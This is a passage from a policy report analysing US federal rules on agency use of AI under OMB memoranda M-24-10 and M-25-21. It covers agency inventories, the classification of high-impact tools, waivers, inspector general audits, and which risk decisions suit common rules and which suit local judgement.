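Under OMB's M-25-21, pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The chief AI officer must approve and track it. Where possible, people must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must also apply the minimum practices where practicable.

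The benefits agency could use this exemption to try the tool on 500 applications in one field office for three months. OMB does not say how large or long a pilot may be, so the chief AI officer would also have to decide whether a two-year pilot in ten offices still counted as "limited". Applicants in a pilot may have more choice than later ones, because OMB does not require notice or an opt-out once the agency fully deploys the tool.

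### What agencies report to OMB

Agencies other than the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies must send OMB an inventory of their AI use cases and publish a version of it. For the 2025 inventory, OMB let them report 20 common uses together, such as drafting documents and transcribing meetings, but they had to list any high-impact use individually. Agencies may withhold information where the law allows it, but not to avoid embarrassment.

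The inventory has nine questions about safeguards for a fully deployed high-impact tool. Seven are multiple-choice, including questions on whether the agency has tested the tool, completed an impact assessment and set up an appeal process. The benefits agency could truthfully report that it had tested its tool whether the pass mark was 70% or 99%. The early yes-or-no FISMA questions had the same weakness.

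The nine questions do not apply to pilots or to uses that the agency considers not high-impact. OMB therefore gets the least information about the risks of tools that an agency may have misclassified. OMB can ask for more, but it would first have to notice a reason to do so.

### What changed from the 2024 rules

OMB's M-24-10, published as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defined two categories of AI. Rights-impacting AI affected matters such as civil rights, equal opportunities and access to government services. Safety-impacting AI could affect matters such as human life, the environment and critical infrastructure. Nine practices applied to both categories, and six more applied only to rights-impacting AI.

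OMB reduced the number of practices from 15 to seven partly by merging several of them, so the change is smaller than it appears. For example, independent review was a separate practice and is now part of the impact assessment. A commentator quoted by IAPP expected agencies to find the single category easier because they would have to make only one determination. Friedler and Selbst find that the two memoranda cover largely the same AI, although the new list of presumed uses leaves out voting systems and many uses in education. Those uses can still be high-impact if they meet the general definition.

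| Decision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| When OMB presumes that a listed use needs safeguards | AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Who can rule out a listed use | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Human review after deployment | At least yearly and after significant changes | Periodically, where feasible |
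| Notice to people affected | Required, with exceptions | Not required outside pilots |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable | Not required outside pilots |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups, reduce harmful ones and keep monitoring | Monitor for adverse effects, including possible breaches of civil rights law |
| Real-world pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under four conditions |
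| Grounds for a waiver | Greater overall risk, or an unacceptable impediment to critical operations | The same |

Agencies probably gained the most discretion from the change in who can exclude a listed use. Under M-24-10, the benefits tool would have fallen under the presumption if it significantly influenced decisions. Only the chief AI officer could have excluded it, and OMB would have received the reasons and supporting evidence within 30 days. Now another official can exclude it with a written notice. That is much easier than getting a waiver, so an agency that wants to avoid the safeguards has more to gain from excluding a use than from seeking a waiver, much as in cybersecurity.

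M-24-10 also barred agencies from using AI if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. M-25-21 still requires agencies to document the benefits and risks, but it replaces that test with a signature from the official who accepts the risk. This makes it clearer who is responsible but gives that official no rule for when to refuse.

Applicants also lost some protection. M-24-10 would normally have required the agency to tell an applicant that AI had contributed to a denial. Under M-25-21, the applicant can still appeal, but may not know that software misread a medical record, and so may not know what to challenge.

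Friedler and Selbst think M-25-21 weakened the rules on discrimination, probably deliberately. M-24-10 covered harmful bias even if it was legal, while M-25-21 refers only to unlawful discrimination. They also point out that the Trump administration rejects disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral rule can discriminate through its effects. Under that theory, a benefits tool that wrongly denied one ethnic group more often could be discriminatory even if it didn't use ethnicity as an input.

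Agencies must still test AI tools, assess their impact, train staff, provide human review and stop using AI that does not comply. The chief AI officer must still decide on waivers personally.

Langevin's comparison of the two memoranda, published by the Federation of American Scientists, is right that OMB dropped the opt-outs and specific notice requirements and added the pilot exemption. But Langevin describes the new waiver test as more permissive, when both memoranda use the same words. Langevin's table presents ongoing monitoring as discontinued, although M-25-21 still requires it and drops only the yearly minimum for human review. Langevin also writes that OMB extended independent review to internal reviewers. The reviewers named in M-24-10 were already internal, though OMB did widen the choice among them.

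Brookings also mistakenly treats the public disclosure of waivers as new, though M-24-10 already required it. Both comparisons could lead readers to look for extra discretion in the waiver rules, but OMB added more of it to the classification rules.

Agencies had to comply with the practices in M-24-10 by 1 December 2024. OMB replaced the memorandum four months later, which left little time to see whether the practices worked.

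### What security has that AI lacks

In April 2025 the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said that accountability for AI would "mirror the existing process for using government IT". This is true of risk acceptance, since an agency official signs for the remaining risk in both cases. But three important parts of the federal cybersecurity system have no full equivalent in the AI rules.

AI has no binding catalog of detailed controls. The closest equivalent is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide for organizations to identify and manage the risks they care about. Friedler and Selbst note that it does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, so an organization with a high tolerance could follow it while doing little or nothing. In M-24-10, OMB encouraged agencies to draw on the framework, but M-25-21 does not mention it.

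The control overlays that NIST proposed in August 2025 could fill part of this gap, because they adapt its existing security catalog to AI systems. However, they address only security. An overlay might help the benefits agency stop an intruder from tampering with its tool, but a secure tool can still deny benefits to people who qualify.

Federal AI rules also have no equivalent of CISA's binding directives. Suppose the supplier's update makes the benefits tool misread a common medical form, and three other agencies use the same product. CISA could order all four agencies to act if the update had created a security flaw, but this error is not one. Under M-25-21, each agency would have to notice the problem through its own monitoring and decide what to do. OMB could issue new guidance, and the council of chief AI officers could pass on a warning, but the memorandum sets up no procedure for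 urgent orders.

An agency's inspector general (IG) does not have to evaluate its AI program every year. In M-24-10, OMB suggested that agencies consider including their IG's office on their AI governance boards, but M-25-21 leaves out this suggestion. An IG can still choose to audit an AI tool, and the yearly FISMA evaluation may cover the security of the system the tool runs on. But in a security evaluation, an IG could find that every login check worked without examining whether the tool made good recommendations.

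The AI safeguards also have a weaker legal basis than the cybersecurity requirements, because FISMA itself requires binding security standards and yearly evaluations. Congress required OMB to issue AI guidance and agencies to publish inventories, but it did not write the seven practices into law. The executive order that told OMB to create minimum practices is no longer in force, as Friedler and Selbst explain. A future OMB director could therefore rewrite or drop most of the practices without new legislation.

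### Rules for buying AI

OMB has added more central rules on AI contracts than on how agencies use AI. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, came out the same day as M-25-21 and replaced a 2024 memorandum on buying AI. According to MeriTalk, M-25-22 directs agencies to initially assess whether a system they want to buy is likely to have high-impact uses. Contracts for such uses must ensure compliance with the minimum practices.

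The benefits agency would therefore have to think about safeguards before choosing a supplier, when it could more easily demand test results and notice of updates than after signing. Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* reports that M-25-22 also requires agencies to bring together experts in law, technology, procurement, privacy and civil liberties when they plan a purchase. The memo tries to keep agencies from depending on one supplier. If the benefits agency could not easily replace its tool, it would struggle to carry out its duty to stop using the tool when it failed.

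OMB's December 2025 memorandum on large language models added requirements about truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to put these into their procurement policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break them. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration then issued its own AI-specific purchasing rules, due to take effect on 19 October 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested.

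Common contract terms can save agencies from negotiating separately with the same supplier, much as FedRAMP does for cloud services. They can also require a supplier to provide information that an agency needs for testing. But they can't determine how much a caseworker relies on an AI system's recommendation, so a benefits agency would still have to decide whether its use of the system was high-impact.

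## What agencies did with their discretion over AI

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the seven minimum practices in place for any high-impact AI they were using, or stop using it. Several large departments published nothing that month showing that they had complied. Others had less to do because they had decided that a tool was not high-impact after all, and hardly any agencies used a waiver.

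### The deadline of 3 April 2026

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied and read the inventories agencies had posted. The table shows the public record in April.

| Agency | High-impact uses listed | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 90 deployed | Answers to all nine safeguard questions |
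| Labor | 1 | All in place, according to the department |
| NASA | 1 | Monitoring and independent review unfinished |
| State | 2 | Some in place, but no information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 1 deployed | Some missing |
| Energy | 2 deployed, until Energy reclassified them | No longer required for those two |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | No risk levels given | Unclear |
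| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration (SBA) | None | Not required |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security (DHS), Justice, Transportation | No updated inventory | Unclear |

Some agencies' statements did not match their inventories. NASA said its one high-impact tool had the proper guardrails, but its inventory entry showed two of them unfinished. A State Department spokesperson said the department had not decommissioned any of its AI, but the new inventory listed a former high-impact pilot as retired.

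The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every AI use that did not meet the requirements. Its one high-impact tool removes personal information from records. Labor's previous inventory did not list risk levels, so outsiders can't tell how many high-impact uses it had before the deadline.

VA's 90 tools include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department retired four other high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, so the deadline may have led it to take a few unready tools out of service.

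The five departments with no update include some of the government's main users of AI in law enforcement. The FBI, part of Justice, had nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition. It had not finished the required assessments before the deadline, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. At DHS, immigration agents were using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs. FedScoop reported early in the year that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was still working on the app's impact assessment.

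When DHS posted its updated AI inventory in July, it had answered most of the safeguard questions for its more than 50 high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department had been through two government shutdowns, one of which had lasted more than 50 days by April. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024. DHS should have stopped using any tool that lacked a required safeguard between April and July, but without an updated inventory, nobody outside the department could tell whether it had.

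### What VA's completed inventory left out

VA had the most complete record, but it answered the safeguard questions only for tools it had classified as high-impact. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two tools that VA had not classified that way, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Both are general-purpose assistants that staff may use with patients' health information. Clinical staff used them to draft notes and summarize patients' care. Of 135 prompts staff shared in an internal application, 79 were clinical.

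VA had classified a similar tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact, so it had to test the tool and arrange human oversight before doctors used it to draft notes. Neither requirement applied when a doctor pasted details of a visit into VA GPT and asked for a note. The agency, its mission and the task were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how VA had interpreted the rule.

VA's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and said users were responsible for checking the results. The inspector general called this comparison flawed because a chat tool synthesizes information. The notes it produces can therefore contain statements that appear nowhere in the patient's record.

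In memorandum M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy as well as manage risk, and the auditors thought the memorandum had influenced VA. VA's leaders had put rapid access to the tools ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical", according to the audit as quoted in FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*.

VA's position has some merit, because most uses of a chat tool are harmless and OMB classifies uses of AI rather than products. But by that reasoning VA should have assessed the clinical uses separately, and it could not measure how common they were. It also could not identify notes that AI had written, so it could not look for patterns in their errors. VA agreed to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact. VA OIG finished its interviews in February 2026, so its review did not test the 90 sets of answers that VA published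 in April.

### Correcting a classification or avoiding the safeguards

An agency that removes a tool from the high-impact category may be correcting a mistake. Suppose it lists a chatbot as high-impact and then finds that staff use it only to draft emails. The safeguards would waste time, and the agency should reclassify the tool. But if caseworkers use the chatbot to summarize benefit claims, and the agency reclassifies it the week testing is due, the agency is probably trying to avoid the safeguards.

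The best evidence of a correction is a specific reason that somebody can check, such as a record of which decisions the tool feeds into. The agency should also have classified similar tools the same way and kept the results of any tests it had already done. Timing is weaker evidence, because a deadline also gives an honest agency a reason to review its list.

The agencies' public explanations mostly fall short of this:

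| Tool | Change in 2026 | Published reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Energy) | High-impact to not high-impact | None |
| Records management system (EPA) | High-impact to not high-impact | None specific to the tool |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (Customs and Border Protection) | High-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not to be | None |
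| Consular Consolidated Database (DHS) | High-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not to be | It works as a search function, and its output is not a principal basis for decisions |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Deployed to pilot | None |
| Answer Engine (Transportation Security Administration) | Raised to high-impact | None |

Energy did not answer FedScoop's questions about the Copilot tools. A correction is plausible, since these are general office assistants and a laboratory may never use them to make decisions about members of the public. But VA's experience shows that a product's name doesn't determine its risk, because the same kind of assistant can draft a memo in a laboratory or a patient's notes in a hospital.

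The EPA said only that it was checking the status of its AI uses across its offices and would take any necessary corrective action. It kept its other deployed high-impact tool in the high-impact category, although that tool had not yet met all the requirements. An agency that only wanted to escape the deadline would have had more reason to reclassify that tool too. This is modest evidence in the EPA's favour, but a sentence from the agency explaining what the records system does would have been better evidence.

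DHS gave a proper reason for just one of its downgrades, that of the Consular Consolidated Database. DHS officers use this tool when they screen visa applications, and it uses facial recognition to detect fraud. DHS claims that the tool is only an advanced search. That could be wrong, but an auditor could test it by checking what officers did after the tool reported a possible match.

Customs and Border Protection's reclassification of its mobile identity tool is harder to defend. The agency gave no reason for it and deleted the answers about safeguards that it had published earlier. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that this might be the most troubling entry. The reclassified tool isn't required to have the safeguards, so DHS may have thought the answers irrelevant. But deleting them removed evidence that would have helped outsiders judge the reclassification.

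ICE instead kept its license plate tool in the high-impact category but moved it back to the pilot stage. Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration. DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. A tool can return to the pilot stage if the agency cuts back its use, but ICE did not say it had done so. It also deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress".

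The inventory also listed some tools as less far along than they were. ICE's translation service for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, but the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed. DHS had listed a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. Because some of the original entries were unreliable, it is harder to infer bad intent from the later changes.

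Not every change reduced oversight. DHS reclassified Answer Engine, a screening tool, as high-impact and described its safeguards. It also retired two high-impact ICE tools: one that screened job applicants' résumés, and Hurricane Score, which had rated since 2019 how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. DHS did not explain either decision, so the retirements could be evidence that the safeguards worked or that the tools were of little use.

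### Compliance plans and waivers

OMB required agencies to publish plans for complying with M-25-21 by the end of September 2025. Treasury published its plan in December, according to the IRS. Langevin compared how four other agencies planned to identify high-impact AI and handle waivers:

| Agency | Identifying high-impact AI | Waivers |
|---|---|---|
| DHS | Its own framework | The chief AI officer works with other officials and relies on a written risk assessment; yearly review |
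| GSA | An AI safety team reviews possible cases | Staff apply to the chief AI officer and a board of senior leaders |
| Labor | An impact assessment form that assigns a risk category | None expected; no separate process |
| Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency | A governance body still developing its procedure | None expected; policy still in development |

Some of these differences are harmless. DHS runs dozens of high-impact tools and may well need a formal waiver process, while Labor has only one and can probably manage without such a process. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., is small and has limited resources. If it adopted a risk-scoring tool, an unfinished procedure would matter a great deal, because a bad score could lead to someone losing their freedom.

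Langevin treats DHS and Labor as examples of agencies able to build sound procedures. But a detailed plan poorly predicted what an agency published. DHS had one of the more developed systems but posted its update months late. GSA has a team that reviews possible high-impact uses, but it did not identify which uses were high-impact in its inventory. Labor had no separate waiver process and reported full compliance.

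Agencies rarely used their power to grant waivers. FedScoop found that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in effect. Its chief AI officer had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department also listed that tool as not high-impact, so either the classification was wrong or the tool did not need a waiver.

Exclusions were much more common than waivers, as one would expect, since they are much easier to get. According to MeriTalk, DHS's January inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that DHS determined were not. Many of the 46 exclusions may be correct, but counting only waivers would miss nearly all of DHS's decisions not to apply the safeguards.

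### The first audits

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) met several of OMB's early deadlines. It appointed a chief AI officer and published a strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found much less progress on internal work. The department had not updated its policies for AI, written a policy on generative AI or put the minimum practices in place.

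The auditors picked eight AI uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, then asked USDA for its analysis of each. USDA had not performed or documented these analyses as OMB required, so it had not shown that it had made the judgement OMB left to it. Because the auditors chose the eight deliberately, the result can't show how common the problem was among the department's 82 operational uses.

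USDA OIG also found that 73 of the 82 uses began without an authorization to operate. USDA's own regulations require one for every IT system and leave officials no discretion. USDA broke this old, simple security rule as well as the new AI rules, so vague wording in M-25-21 can't be the whole explanation. The auditors blamed the department for putting AI adoption ahead of controls.

USDA agreed with the findings and said it would require an impact assessment for every AI use, using a template OMB had developed. It expected to do this in September 2026, almost six months after OMB's deadline for having the safeguards in place.

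The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had done some of the necessary work but kept poor records of it. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes a September audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, who oversees the agency. IRS staff told the auditors that they checked whether the data for each AI model were good enough and suited to the purpose. The IRS had documents setting out its testing procedures for one of five use cases, but no testing documents for the other four.

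A model that selects tax returns for audit, for example, could learn from old data that over-represent one kind of taxpayer. If staff checked for this problem but kept no record, their successors can't repeat the check and an auditor can't tell how thorough it was. IRS managers accepted that better records would probably improve their decisions, but they had not made record-keeping a priority. The agency said it had since adopted the auditors' recommendations on data quality.

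The IRS had also not assessed the risks of some of its AI (Cohn 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). It promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. During those seven months, any such tool without an assessment should have had a waiver or been out of use.

A shortage of skilled staff probably contributed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, 65 of them either too sensitive for the public inventory or exempt from it as research. GAO reported that staff cuts had left the agency without enough skilled employees to develop or support new AI tools, and that it had no plan for finding out which skills it needed. GAO also found that some tools were missing from the inventory, so the people responsible for safeguards may not have known about them.

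The Small Business Administration (SBA) had listed no high-impact uses, but it also had no process for identifying them. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found its AI strategy unfinished and its AI governance board yet to meet. The SBA's inventory therefore showed only that nobody had identified a high-impact use. The National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also listed none. Their answers may be more reliable, since both have had well-rated security programs, but those ratings don't show how carefully they classified their AI.

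The inspector general singled out a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic relief loans. The SBA had hired Palantir, a data analysis company, for $300,000 to run the pilot in January. The inspector general believed the pilot's model was high-impact, but managers said it did not qualify, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent.

Each side could defend its reading of "principal basis", depending on whether investigators examine a flagged loan from scratch or treat the flag as enough to start a case. But the SBA had left the pilot out of its inventory, and OMB's guidance requires agencies to report pilots, as FedScoop notes. That omission is a clearer failure because it doesn't depend on how the phrase is read. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for spotting high-impact uses, without conceding that this model was one.

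The SBA published no inventory of its AI from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, although it had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses, none of them close to full implementation. GAO recommended that the SBA write policies and procedures for its AI reporting. SBA OIG also found in its latest audit that the agency's security program had got worse in three areas, including the management of risks and assets. Weak asset management will probably also make it harder for the agency to keep track of its AI.

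### Gaps that came before M-25-21

Agencies had trouble complying with AI rules well before OMB gave them more discretion in 2025. A 2019 executive order required 40 agencies to publish AI plans, and only five did. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, compares this with the response to the 2024 memorandum M-24-10. By October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. The two groups of agencies differ, but that difference does not easily explain a rise from 12% to 86%.

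Of the 42 agencies that filed a plan, 25 said they were developing guidance on generative AI, but only 14 mentioned safeguards for it and only nine explained how those safeguards worked. USDA similarly has a published strategy but no internal policy on generative AI.

Wang and colleagues also found that 89% of publicly named chief AI officers held another senior post. About two thirds of agencies requested no money specifically for AI in their 2025 budgets. Those that did, excluding the Department of Defense, asked for an average of $270,000 to support the chief AI officer's work. That might pay for one or two specialists, very little for an agency with dozens of tools to review.

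Central bodies missed deadlines as well. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance and the Office of Personnel Management to create an occupational category for AI specialists. GAO found in 2023 that neither had done so, according to Wang and colleagues. A year later, GAO found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the AI management and staffing requirements it checked from a new executive order. The Stanford researchers note that the government had begun to pay much more attention to whether agencies carried out such requirements.

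Langevin also cites a 2023 study that could verify the completion of fewer than 40% of the actions the main federal AI policies required of agencies. Nearly half of the agencies had published no inventory even though they demonstrably used machine learning. Agencies were already inconsistent before M-25-21, which may have made them more so.

### Mission, capacity and interpretation

Agencies' missions explain much of the variation in how many high-impact uses they list. VA treats patients and DHS screens travellers, and OMB presumes that many uses of AI in such work are high-impact, whereas the National Science Foundation mostly gives out research grants. Missions explain much less about whether an agency finished its safeguards, gave reasons for a downgrade or left a pilot off its list.

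Limited capacity could explain why the IRS and the SBA fell short. FedScoop reported that the IRS's IT workforce had shrunk by 16% since the start of the administration, while the number of AI uses in the agency's public inventory rose from 49 to 61 in a year. Capacity does not explain the result at NASA, which has plenty of technical expertise but did not finish the safeguards for its only high-impact tool, while VA reported on 90. Justice and DHS are large departments with established AI programs, yet both missed the deadline for publishing their safeguards. Priorities seem to have mattered at least as much as resources, as they did at USDA.

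Differences in interpretation best explain the disputes over classification. The VA put two tools that do similar work into different categories. The SBA and its inspector general disagreed about how to classify the same model. DHS gave reasons for some downgrades in its inventory but not for others. The Transportation Security Administration wrote that an appeal process was "not applicable" to Answer Engine, a tool that Bowman thought could lead to somebody being detained or unable to travel. Bowman suspected that several people had checked the inventory by different standards, which would be unsurprising in a federated department.

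These explanations overlap, and the first year's evidence can't separate them well. An agency short of experts may misread the definition, and an agency that wants to move quickly may find a lenient reading convincing. Auditors have examined only a few agencies and may have picked some of them because they expected problems. All the agencies worked under the same memorandum, so there is no comparison with a system in which OMB classified the tools itself.

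The evidence is also mostly about paperwork. VA's 90 completed entries show that the department reported on its safeguards, but not whether doctors caught more of the software's mistakes. NASA's unfinished review doesn't mean that its tool harmed anyone. To show whether the safeguards improved results, agencies would have to publish error rates or successful appeals, and compare tools that had the safeguards with similar tools that didn't.

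One round of inventories also can't show whether agencies are learning. Next year's could provide the first evidence, for example if DHS starts to explain every downgrade. It would be stronger evidence if other agencies that provide health care reassessed their chat tools after reading about VA's, before their own auditors told them to.

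## Which AI risk decisions suit a common rule and which need local judgement

Agencies can share a definition of high-impact AI, a reporting format and a testing method. They have much less reason to share a pass mark, because an error rate that is tolerable in one program may be unacceptable in another. The cybersecurity record therefore applies more to some AI risk decisions than to others.

### What AI risk has in common with cybersecurity

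Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, treats federal cybersecurity as a case study for AI. In both fields, the government bought new technology largely from outside suppliers, NIST wrote a risk management framework, and officials turned to contracts to make suppliers comply. Agencies also share suppliers in both fields, so many could benefit from a single careful test, but a faulty update could harm them all.

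Federal cybersecurity and AI oversight both rely on organizations to report on themselves. The Department of Defense at first let contractors attest that they met its cybersecurity rules. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. Nine firms are a small sample, but agencies' answers about their AI safeguards deserve similar caution, since each agency fills in its own inventory and outsiders rarely check it.

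Expertise is also scarce in both fields. Langevin reports that a recruitment drive under President Biden brought at least 200 AI experts into government, and that 317,000 federal workers left in 2025. Many of the recruits were still on probation, which made them easier to dismiss, and it is hard to tell how many remain.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A server without a critical update is vulnerable at any agency, although the damage from a break-in varies. Judging an AI error, however, requires knowing what the agency does with the output. Langevin describes two programs that show why. VA uses a model called REACH VET to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary call, while a miss could lead to a death. Medicare's WISeR program is meant to test AI in prior authorization, the step in which an insurer approves a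 treatment before paying for it. A false alarm there could delay care that a patient needs. VA should probably accept many more false alarms than Medicare does.

Good performance is also harder to specify for AI than for security. An auditor can check whether a database is encrypted, but two experienced doctors may disagree about whether an AI summary of a medical file is good enough. Assessing compensating controls in security takes similar judgement, but AI requires it more often.

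AI models can change quickly, and a new version may be better on average but worse at one agency's task. The agency may therefore want to keep the old version until it has tested the new one. Security staff also deal with constant updates, but they usually want to install them as soon as possible.

People also need a way to contest AI decisions. If a tool misreads an applicant's file, the applicant may be the only person able to notice. Appeals can therefore reveal errors as well as correct them.

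The weakest-link argument for common cybersecurity rules mostly doesn't apply to AI, because one agency's bad AI tool rarely makes another agency's tools worse. AI agents are an exception because they can act on other systems without a person approving each step. An agent with too much access could damage records that several agencies share.

### One tool at two agencies

Suppose a supplier sells the same fraud-detection tool to an agency that makes emergency loans and to one that pays pensions. At both, the tool flags 90% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Fraud accounts for 10% of the loan applications but only 1% of the pension applications. For every 10,000 applications, the results are:

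| | Loan agency | Pension agency |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications | 1,000 | 100 |
| Frauds caught | 900 | 90 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 10 |
| Honest applications wrongly flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 15% |
| Share of all applications judged correctly | 94.5% | 95.0% |

Honest applicants to the pension agency outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to one, so even a 5% error rate leads it to flag far more honest applicants than fraudulent ones.

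An accuracy threshold would not reveal this problem. The tool's overall accuracy is slightly higher at the pension agency, and both uses would pass a 94% threshold but fail a 96% one. At the pension agency, a useless tool that never flagged anybody would pass the 96% threshold, because it would be right about the 99% of applicants who are honest.

A rule about the share of correct flags would not work much better. If OMB required at least half of all flags to be right, the loan agency would pass and the pension agency would fail. Failing the pension agency makes sense if a flag stops a payment, but if a flag only prompts a clerk to phone the applicant, 5.5 unnecessary calls for each fraud caught may be worthwhile. The loan agency would pass even if it cancelled loans automatically, which would hurt 450 honest applicants in every 10,000.

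Both agencies could still use the same testing procedure. Each would first write down what happens to a flagged applicant and how many wrong flags it will accept for each fraud caught. It would then draw a random sample of its own past applications and have investigators decide, without seeing the tool's flags, which were fraudulent. Finally, the agency would report how many fraudulent applications the tool caught and missed, and how many honest ones it flagged and cleared.

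The procedure should set a minimum number of fraudulent cases rather than applications, because the precision of the measured catch rate depends on how many frauds the sample contains. A sample of 1,000 applications would contain about 100 frauds at the loan agency but only about 10 at the pension agency. If the tool caught 9 of those 10, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Catching 90 of 100 would narrow the range to about 82–95%. The pension agency would need a random sample of about 10,000 applications to get an equally precise result. It could save work by adding known frauds from its files, but those may be the easiest to catch.

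### Dividing up the decisions

In this example, agencies can share the test method but judge the results separately. Most other decisions about AI risk can be divided in a similar way.

| Decision | Common part | Local part |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What counts as high-impact, with worked examples | The facts of each use |
| Inventory format | Questions, tool identifiers and a log of changes | The answers |
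| Model testing | Tests of widely used products | Tests of tools built for one agency |
| Local validation | The method and the minimum evidence | A test on the agency's own cases |
| Risk tolerance | Outer limits, and a duty to set a pass mark before testing | The balance between kinds of error |
| Waivers | Grounds, expiry dates and review of renewals | Urgent decisions |
| Incident reporting | What to report, how soon and to whom | Detection and repair |
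| Appeals | Notice and timely human review | The procedure |
| Audit | Questions and rating thresholds | Which tools to examine first |

#### Definitions and inventories

Disputes over classification are a good reason for OMB to explain its definition further. M-25-21 lists fraud detection among the uses presumed to be high-impact, so every agency that buys a fraud tool could repeat the Small Business Administration's dispute over the words "principal basis". OMB could settle many such disputes at once with examples. It might state that a tool's flag is a principal basis for stopping a payment if the agency stops the payment before anyone has investigated.

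A shared interpretation can also spread a mistake. If OPM's advice on hiring tools, as FedScoop reported it, is too lenient, agencies across the government may now follow it, including some that would have been stricter on their own.

Agencies have little reason to use their own inventory formats, because their missions rarely affect how they should list their tools. OMB already prescribes a format, but agencies don't always follow it. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and its immigration agency have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards. A permanent number for each tool and a public log of changes would at least stop an agency from quietly deleting its earlier answers when it reclassifies a tool.

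#### Testing and risk tolerance

M-25-21 already tells agencies to reuse each other's models, code and assessments of AI performance. Shared testing makes the most sense for general products such as chatbots. One laboratory could measure how often a chatbot invents facts, or whether instructions hidden in a document can mislead it, and publish the results for every agency.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's office for testing AI models, could do some of this work. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law. But no central laboratory could tell the pension agency how common fraud is among its applicants, or how its clerks handle flagged cases.

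Local validation can also find errors that a supplier's test on other data, such as loan applications, would miss. Suppose the pension agency's older records cause the tool to flag 8% of honest applicants instead of 5%. Only about 10% of its flags would then be correct.

The gaps in the Internal Revenue Service's records suggest that agencies might not document these tests unless they have to. A common rule could require them to keep the results. The National Archives sees no "one size fits all" way to preserve AI-related material, and its guidance explains that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). That flexibility is sensible for a request to shorten an email, but not for validation results, because an auditor can't check a test that left no record.

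Agencies should have the most freedom in setting their tolerance for risk. The pension agency should act on a flag only if catching one fraud is worth more than the harm from 5.5 wrong flags, while the figure for the loan agency is 0.5. OMB can't tell whether either condition holds without knowing what happens to flagged applicants. But the official who sets the tolerance often benefits from launching the tool. Making agencies publish their limits before testing would stop them from choosing limits to fit the results. OMB or Congress could also prohibit a few uses, such as cutting off a pension because of a flag alone.

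#### Waivers and incidents

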